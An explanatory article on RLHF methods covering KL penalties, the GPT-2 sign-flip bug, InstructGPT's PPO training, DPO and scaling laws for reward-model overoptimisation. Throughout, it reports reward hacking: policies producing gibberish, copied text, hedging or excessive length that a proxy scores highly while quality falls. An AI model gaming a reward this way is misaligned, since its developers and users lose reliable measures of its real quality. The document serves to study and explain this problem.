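To show what happens without the penalty, the researchers trained a model to raise the score of a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews. One prompt ended partway through a sentence about a man who "had given" a woman a great deal. The original model continued that she "had been unable to give it back". The model trained without a penalty wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" and gave the same continuation in every other example the paper prints. The classifier rated such text 99.97% positive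 because it had learned to separate good reviews from bad ones, not to give nonsense a low score.

They also tried a bonus for entropy alone, which keeps the −log π term and drops log ρ. The output was a little more varied but still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and it scored just as well. Nonsense can also be varied, so the reference model is needed to keep the text coherent.

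Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, repeated this comparison on TL;DR summaries with newer models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate where training with a KL penalty was stable, all three models trained with an entropy bonus soon raised their measured reward at the expense of summary quality. Lower learning rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well with no bonus. The researchers explain the difference by how each term responds to drift. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, pulling it back, while an entropy bonus gives more reward to any text that becomes less likely under the policy, regardless of the reference. They ran each setting only once, so it is hard to interpret the odd result that every entropy setting failed for the middle-sized model.

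### The night the signs flipped

A bug in the GPT-2 project led to the opposite combination, a working penalty with a faulty reward. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the labellers liked least. The researchers had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative even when its tone was positive. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in natural English, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished.

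The paper reports that the bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty too, which is puzzling at first. Flipping each sign once would give −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the model to write text that is unlikely under the reference and should lead to gibberish. The pseudonymous Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, offers an explanation that fits the outcome. The code may have inverted the penalty on its own and then inverted the whole sum:

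−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The penalty's sign would then have flipped twice and returned to normal, while the reward's sign flipped once. This is a reconstruction, since OpenAI never published the exact details, but it fits what the two terms do. In the gibberish experiment, the reward had the right sign but nothing kept the text fluent. Here the penalty kept the text fluent by holding the model close to the reference, even though the reward had the wrong sign. The penalty offered little protection against bad content, because GPT-2 could write fluent text of almost any kind.

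### Choosing how far the model may move

A fixed β sets the price of drift but not the amount. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL(π‖π_ref), which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks they therefore chose a target value and let a controller adjust β during training:

e_t = (KL(π_t‖π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

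β_{t+1} = β_t × (1 + 0.1 × e_t)

Suppose the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 11. The error e is 0.1, and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit cuts it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one step. If the policy stays that far away, the increases compound and β doubles after about 35 steps. When the policy is below the target, β falls and the penalty on drift weakens.

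The KL targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. At 10 nats, a text sampled from the trained model is on average (geometric mean) e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under that model as under the reference. Spread over the 24 tokens of a continuation, this is only about 0.4 nats, or a factor of 1.5, per token.

The researchers also checked how close training came to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, using a smaller GPT-2 and the review classifier as the reward. They estimated the average reward of the optimum, which is the tilted distribution, by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, the policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL, but longer training closed most of the gap.

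For the summaries, they used fixed values of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Later practice has mostly followed this simpler choice. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* reports that TRL, a widely used training library, once included the adaptive controller but has since dropped it, and that the open-instruct code base uses a constant β of 0.05. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty itself as the most popular way to limit drift in training on human preferences as of 2026, usually with an instruction-tuned model as the reference.

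### Style: a small change to what the model could already do

The style tasks needed only 5,000 human comparisons. On 1,024 new passages, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the untuned model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference.

In one example, three characters approach a constable at the counter of a police station. The untuned model has the visitors introduce themselves or ask for an officer. After reinforcement learning, the constable smiles and is pleased to see them. GPT-2 could already write such sentences, and the researchers had trained it further on books before the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning only had to make one kind of continuation more common, which may explain why so few comparisons were enough.

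Labellers preferred the model trained on their choices to one trained on the review classifier's scores 77% of the time. But the same pool of labellers supplied the training data and judged the results, so these figures measure how well the model learned their preferences.

### Summaries: the same training from two starts

To produce a summary, the model read a post or article followed by "TL;DR:", a cue that often introduces a short summary online. The main runs used 60,000 comparisons. One run started from the pretrained model and never saw a human-written summary, while another started from a model that had first been trained to imitate the summaries in the data set. The table compares each model before and after reinforcement learning. The copying rates are the share of summary sentences that also appear in the source text, as reported in OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning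 GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers checked accuracy themselves on 30 summaries for each entry, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported all its statements.

| | Copied, TL;DR | Copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Pretrained, then reinforcement learning | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |
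| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |

When reinforcement learning started from the pretrained model, the model learned to copy text from the article, though it was fairly selective about what it copied. Its summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative preamble. When training started from the supervised model, the model mostly continued to paraphrase.

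The researchers suggest how the copying developed. The pretrained model usually got facts wrong in its own words, but it sometimes copied a sentence, and a copied sentence is nearly always true. The instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so copied summaries tended to score above the model's average, and training made copying more common. The starting model therefore influences which high-reward behaviour training finds, because it determines both what the policy tries and the average score those attempts are compared with.

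How often a model copied before reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain how often it copied afterwards. On news articles, the supervised model started out copying twice as often as the pretrained one but ended up copying far less. Its other summaries were also accurate more often (19 out of 30, against 6), so copying may have had less of an advantage over them. This explanation fits the news articles better than the Reddit posts, where supervised training had barely improved accuracy. The KL penalty probably contributed too, if it kept each policy close to its starting model. The two runs may also have produced different reward models, because labellers judged texts from the policy being trained. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

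### What the labellers preferred

On 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles, labellers preferred the copier to the model that had a supervised start before reinforcement learning. They also preferred the copier to the human-written summaries, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news. A baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the copier, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

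Accuracy explains part of this. The models that paraphrased often did it badly, for example by swapping names or combining sentences in ways that made them false. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers rejected the human summaries, which the researchers found to be accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's explanation is that labellers wanted to work quickly, and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Labellers also often disagreed with the researchers about which of four texts was best. They agreed about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for two researchers and 25% for random choices.

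ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, gave the opposite ranking. The model with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning scored highest among the trained models on both data sets. This is partly to be expected, since it had been trained to imitate such summaries. The demonstrations tended to paraphrase, which the labellers' choices did not favour, and the model that started from them kept some of that tendency. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one trusts the demonstrations or the labellers, and on how much accuracy matters.

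Stiennon and colleagues adopted the supervised start in the follow-up and used the supervised model as the reference for the KL penalty. They also used larger models, trained the labellers more closely, and collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Reinforcement learning slightly reduced copying in the model with 6.7 billion parameters, where the overlap between summaries and posts, measured in pairs of consecutive words, fell from 49% to 46%. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. Because so many things changed at once, the improvement cannot all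 be attributed to the supervised start, and better labels may have mattered as much.

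## InstructGPT in 2022: what reinforcement learning added to instruction tuning

Stiennon and colleagues had used reinforcement learning after supervised training for a single task, summarising. With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the same sequence to whatever its customers asked of GPT-3, such as stories, lists of ideas, rewrites and answers to questions. The versions that OpenAI sold at the time differed from the ones in its paper. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says they were trained with a "similar but slightly different training method", which, according to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, was apparently not technically reinforcement learning. InstructGPT is long obsolete, but its three-stage training process is still the usual point of comparison for newer methods, and *RLHF & Alignment* (2025), a set of notes on a Stanford course, still presents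 it as the classic process.

### Three stages and their data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. For the supervised stage, they wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. The researchers trained their main SFT models on these demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations started rising after one pass, but further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings. A model can therefore write better answers while getting worse at predicting what a labeller would have written.

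For the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. With y_w for the preferred answer in a pair and y_l for the other, the loss is

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

summed over the pairs for one prompt and averaged over prompts. Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), as in the earlier formula for predicted preferences. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, σ is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If it scores one point lower, the pair adds 1.31.

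Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs of answers to a prompt together in one training batch. When they shuffled the pairs and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, since each answer appears in up to eight pairs. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had contributed to their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other about as often, so the reward models could hardly have scored much higher.

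Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. The policy generated 256,000 answers to them, roughly eight per prompt, and the reward model scored each one. The policy started from a separate SFT model, not the 16-pass one. This separate model was trained for two passes with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, and it also served as π_ref.

### One training step with PPO

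The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. In each step, the policy samples an answer to each of 512 prompts, and the reward model scores the finished answers.

Training then subtracts the KL penalty, which here guards against overoptimisation of the reward model. Each token costs

β × ( log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens) )

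and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The token costs add up to the penalty for the whole answer. The paper's appendix gives β as 0.02, so the policy pays one point of reward for 50 nats of drift. Under the reward model's formula, one point is the difference between an even chance of being preferred and a 73% chance. Human ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

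The next task is to estimate how much each token helped. PPO uses a value function for this, a second network that reads the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the reward still to come. In InstructGPT it had six billion parameters and began as a copy of the reward model. Take an invented answer of three tokens with a score of 1.2:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log π − log π_ref | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
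| Reward after the penalty | −0.010 | +0.004 | +1.180 |
| Predicted reward to come, before the token | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Surprise | −0.110 | +0.404 | +0.080 |

The surprise is the token's reward plus the next prediction, minus the previous prediction. Token 2 improved the answer most, since the expected reward jumped after the policy wrote it. In PPO, a token's advantage combines its own surprise with those of later tokens, usually with less weight on more distant ones. PPO therefore assigns credit more specifically than the basic policy gradient, which gives every token the advantage of the whole answer. However, this credit depends on the quality of the predictions, and the second network that makes them takes up memory. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, doesn't use a second network to make predictions.

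Finally comes the clipped update. The 512 answers are split into eight groups of 64, and the policy changes after each group, so by the second group it is no longer quite the policy that wrote the answers. For each token, PPO tracks the ratio

w = π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_old(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

where π_old is the policy that sampled the answers, and maximises

min( w × A, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

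where A is the token's advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer limit. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the formula stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases at 0.08. Other tokens can still push the probability past these limits, because they all share the same parameters.

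Clipping restrains how far the policy moves within each step. Small changes could still add up to a large one over the 500 steps of an InstructGPT run, and only the KL penalty measures the total drift from π_ref.

### The pretraining term

PPO made the models worse at several standard language tasks, a cost that the researchers call an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added a term to the objective:

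E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ E_{pretraining text}[ log π(text) ]

The added term is ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data, weighted by γ = 27.8, with eight pieces of text for every rollout. In the paper, "InstructGPT" refers only to models trained with this term, so InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage also included supervised learning.

The scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt, show the damage and the repair:

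| | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with calculation | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term recovered less of the lost performance when prompts contained no solved examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. Imitation alone could therefore cause most of the loss, and the pretraining term did not reverse it.

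A stronger KL penalty could not make up for leaving out the pretraining term. The researchers raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty probably fell short because it applies only to the policy's responses to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term applies to a wide range of text. The pretraining term also works in the direction of forward KL, so it penalises the model for giving little probability to text it used to predict well.

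### What labellers preferred

Labellers ranked the PPO models highest, followed by the SFT models, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and GPT-3 without one. The pretraining term made little difference to this ranking. At 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time and to the prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

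InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The researchers also tuned GPT-3 on T0 and FLAN, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. These models won 26.8% (T0) and 29.8% (FLAN) of comparisons with the same SFT model, which had learned from demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade easily, such as classification and question answering. Those two uses made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

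The poor results of T0 and FLAN are evidence more about the choice of examples than about reinforcement learning, because the SFT model that beat them also learned by imitation. The 73.4% is better evidence for the later stages, but it does not isolate the algorithm's effect. InstructGPT benefited from rankings for 33,000 prompts, which affected the SFT model only when the researchers used the reward model to choose its best version. InstructGPT also started from a different supervised model, and its training included the pretraining term.

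The later stages took far less computation than pretraining. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the largest InstructGPT 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. OpenAI cites this small scale as a reason to think the later training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

### Judging an answer and writing one

The 13,000 demonstrations already improved the model a lot. The usual argument for adding a reward model, rather than collecting more demonstrations, is that judging is easier than writing. A person who could not write a good poem may still recognise one, and ranking nine drafts gives 36 comparisons. Imitation also limits the model to the skill of the people who write the examples, whereas Stiennon and colleagues trained a model whose summaries beat the human-written ones.

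A judgement costs less than a demonstration, but a reward model needs so many judgements that reinforcement learning may not be cheaper overall. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as "prohibitively expensive" for this reason, and instruction tuning as the more common choice. Ouyang and colleagues did not test what the same labellers could have achieved by writing more demonstrations instead, so their results do not show which method is better value for money.

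Judging an answer is easier than writing one only when the labeller can see what is wrong with it. Spotting a false statement in fluent prose may take as much knowledge as avoiding it, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each judged by only one labeller.

### Imitating answers the model does not know

Schulman gave a different argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts that it picks up in pretraining. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already has that fact, it learns to report facts it has. If another demonstration correctly gives "Solo" as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the model has never come across that title, it learns to produce a title without having the fact. The person writing the demonstration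 usually cannot tell which of these is happening.

Examples of "I don't know" teach the model the phrase, but not when to use it. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers earn the scores, so guesses that turn out wrong can become less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

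p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 3, when it is more than 75% likely. If a wrong answer earns 0, the same as admitting ignorance, guessing is never the worse choice. Vempala (2025) makes this point about common training in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and recommends a negative score for errors. Schulman's argument therefore depends on a reward that scores wrong answers below admissions of ignorance. He acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model, trained on rankings, did not show how much better one answer was than another, and that labellers tend to approve of answers that sound right.

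Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, makes a stronger version of Schulman's argument, concluding that truthful answers to factual questions require reinforcement learning. One reader objected that InstructGPT's results show the opposite. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 made up facts in 41.4% of the relevant answers, the SFT model in 7.8% and InstructGPT in 17.2% (21% in the paper). But these figures come from tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Schulman's argument concerns questions the model has to answer from memory.

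TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into common misconceptions, is closer to the point. The paper's appendix has results for the largest models with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, and with one that also tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain:

| | Ordinary prompt: true | Ordinary prompt: true and informative | Cautious prompt: true | Cautious prompt: true and informative |
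|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% | 44% | 24% |
| SFT | 52% | 27% | 85% | 21% |
| PPO | 76% | 75% | 94% | 59% |
| InstructGPT | 71% | 69% | 61% | 32% |

The PPO model did better than the SFT model on every measure, which supports Schulman. With the cautious prompt, though, the SFT model usually avoided falsehoods by giving no useful answer, which fits his view that imitation teaches a model to decline questions without teaching it when to do so. InstructGPT was less truthful than the SFT model under that prompt, so the pretraining term seems to have reduced the gain. The results are indirect evidence, because the questions test popular errors more than gaps in knowledge.

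InstructGPT also sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect that labellers, whom they had told to reward humility, tended to prefer hedged answers, and that the reward model learned to score hedging highly.

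Goldberg's conclusion that reinforcement learning is necessary is too strong. Fine-tuning that changes all of a model's parameters may teach it the missing fact as well as the habit of answering. Developers can also have the base model write the factual demonstrations after seeing a few examples, so that the demonstrations contain mostly what the model already knows. Making the demonstrations more accurate is less reliable. Lin, Gao and colleagues found in *FLAME* that tuning on more factual answers does not necessarily make a model more factual. Goldberg himself points out that reinforcement learning cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, and suggests teaching the phrase by supervised training first.

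### Where the extra information comes from

It is unclear why training a separate reward model would help. The reward model learns about preferences only from a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy then learns from the reward model. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, this process cannot add information about what people prefer. The policy's new answers do not add any either, because the reward model scores them, not a person. Training the policy directly on the comparisons should therefore work at least as well.

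Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, show that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. The tilted distribution links every reward to an optimal policy, and the link can be reversed to write the preference formula in terms of the policy alone:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log( π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x) ) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this formula to the comparisons. In the four-answer example at β = 1, training raised D's probability from 0.05 to 0.177 and B's from 0.30 to 0.39. The two log-ratios differ by 1, which is also the difference between the two answers' rewards. If the policy and the reward model can represent the same preferences, and training finds the exact optimum, DPO produces the same policy as training a reward model first.

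Swamy and colleagues found that using a reward model helped in practice. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. One version learned directly from human comparisons with DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version that used a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher across training sets of different sizes. A round of this training also improved a policy that had already learned from all the comparisons with DPO, without any new human data.

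Both versions used DPO with the same KL penalty, so neither PPO nor a different penalty can explain the difference. The researchers tested two other explanations. The first was that extra samples make the optimum easier to find even when they contain no new information, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. The second was that reward models can make better use of varied data than policies can. When every comparison came from the SFT model's own summaries, starting from the SFT model and using a reward model did only about as well as direct DPO. But a further round with the reward model still improved the policy that DPO had produced, which the second explanation would not predict.

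Their preferred explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that a rule for recognising good answers can be much simpler than a rule for producing them. In a maze, for example, checking a path only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the rule for checking but not the rule for finding. Reinforcement learning then uses the simpler rule to train a policy.

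The comparisons fit many policies, and direct training searches among all of them. The reward model narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule. This resolves the puzzle without creating information, because the restriction is an extra assumption. It helps when people's preferences follow a simple rule.

Several results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. Similarly, in InstructGPT, a six-billion-parameter reward model was enough to improve a policy almost 30 times its size. When policies were used to judge answers by their token probabilities, they predicted held-out preferences less accurately than ordinary reward models trained on the same data.

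Swamy and colleagues then tested two tasks where the advantage should disappear. In one, the model had only two words to summarise a post, so writing was hardly more complex than judging. Using a reward model raised the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with one human-written summary. Judging by this score requires knowing that summary, and a model that knew it could copy it. Here the reward model gave no improvement, although another pass of ordinary DPO gave a small one.

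Both results match the prediction, but they could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement, and a reward model that never sees the human-written summary may just measure overlap with it poorly. All the experiments concern summaries, and they compare against direct preference tuning, not against imitating more demonstrations. The researchers expect the same reasoning to apply to demonstrations, from which a model could also learn a simple rule for judging.

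The argument does not apply to tasks where recognising a good answer is as hard as producing it. These include giving very short answers and matching a hidden text, and may include factual questions that the judge would have to research again. Even for summaries, the advantage should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the policy completely.

Checkable rewards need no such explanation, because each rollout can add information. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* notes that the algorithms are the same when a program replaces the reward model, but a test suite that runs new code gives a result that was not in any earlier data. People can also add information by judging the policy's new answers, as InstructGPT's labellers did for a small part of their comparisons.

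## How far to optimise: experiments with an imperfect reward model

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and reinforcement learning searches for answers that score highly on that estimate. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, a problem called overoptimisation. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies on an early version of their reward model with a range of KL penalties, and labellers compared the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light training but got worse with heavier training, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. One overoptimised policy summarised a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by more misspellings and some swearing. It used nearly the same words to summarise posts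 about a broken fridge and an unpaid share of the rent.

Finding where the decline begins takes many human judgements, because people have to assess the policy at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a second reward model.

### A reward model that stands in for people

The stand-in was InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model, which the researchers called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations, against each proxy. The policy never had access to the gold scores, but the researchers could compute them for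 any answer and so track "true" quality throughout.

The gold model can also score answers wrongly, although the experiment treats its scores as the truth. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the paper lists the answers that a small proxy scored highest in larger and larger samples. The proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, a worse answer than the sponge, yet its gold score was higher, at 0.55. The experiment measures only the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, not any gap between those labels and what people want.

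### Best-of-n sampling and its KL divergence

The researchers optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, as in InstructGPT. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, but its output still follows a different distribution from the reference model's, so it has a KL divergence too:

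KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a single sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the selected answers. The average of log u among them is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375 ≈ 1.84 nats.

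| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, nats | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 10.00 |

The derivation assumes that no two samples are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds log 2, however large n is. In the earlier example with four answers, best-of-16 would produce the rare best answer, D, 56% of the time with a true KL of 1.34 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. Long answers from a language model rarely repeat, so the formula is close to the true KL.

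### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), and set the starting policy's average score to zero. Two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the data. Roughly, α describes how fast true quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which was zero in nearly all these runs. The second curve cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

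With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the curves give these gains:

| KL, nats | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.29 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), which here corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, and the gain falls to zero at four times that KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), or a KL of about 55 nats.

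The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the policy could gain more before quality fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. A larger policy, with six billion parameters, started from a higher score and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

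Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in preference tuning without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. As the KL grew, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. When the constraint was loose, the best model often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

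### Why quality rises and then falls

Suppose first that the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both follow bell curves, the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(true score) / ( Var(true score) + Var(noise) )

If true quality and the proxy's noise have equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is on average one point better in true quality. The true gain is only half the proxy gain, but more selection always increases it, so noise of this kind cannot explain the fall in true quality.

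Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Suppose longer answers were usually better among the labelled pairs. The proxy learns to score length highly, which helps at first because the policy's answers are often too short. Once they are long enough, the proxy still rewards extra length, so the policy keeps lengthening them even though this no longer improves them and may make them worse. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

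One remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model, as in the GPT-2 project. The fitted curve gives an estimate of the benefit. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α_RL − β_RL log(d/k)) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d + β_RL log k)

The extra term, β_RL d log k, offsets part of the decline. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances for each stage can be added together. The researchers tested neither assumption. Ordinary noise lowers α, and retraining would not remove that loss.

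### Equal KL is not equal optimisation

Reinforcement learning needed a much higher KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a much higher KL. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) puts the typical limit for reinforcement learning at about 10 nats in tasks such as summarising. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same KL.

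KL counts every change in the distribution, including changes that don't affect quality. Suppose the reference model begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". A policy that always begins with "Sure" has a KL of 0.69 nats from the reference model, even if both reward models score its answers the same as before. Best-of-n stays close to the reference model and changes the distribution only by choosing high-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the last, so incidental changes can accumulate. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

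The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. A limit in nats that suits one method is therefore a poor guide for another.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that, in runs with different KL penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much like stopping an unpenalised run at that point. OpenAI's earlier projects had intended the penalty to keep the policy among answers that the reward model could score reliably. If it had done so, a penalised policy should have had better true quality than an unpenalised one that had drifted equally far, but the experiments showed no such advantage.

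The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, as the theory of the tilted distribution predicts, since the penalised optimum has the highest expected proxy reward for its KL. But the additional proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold score.

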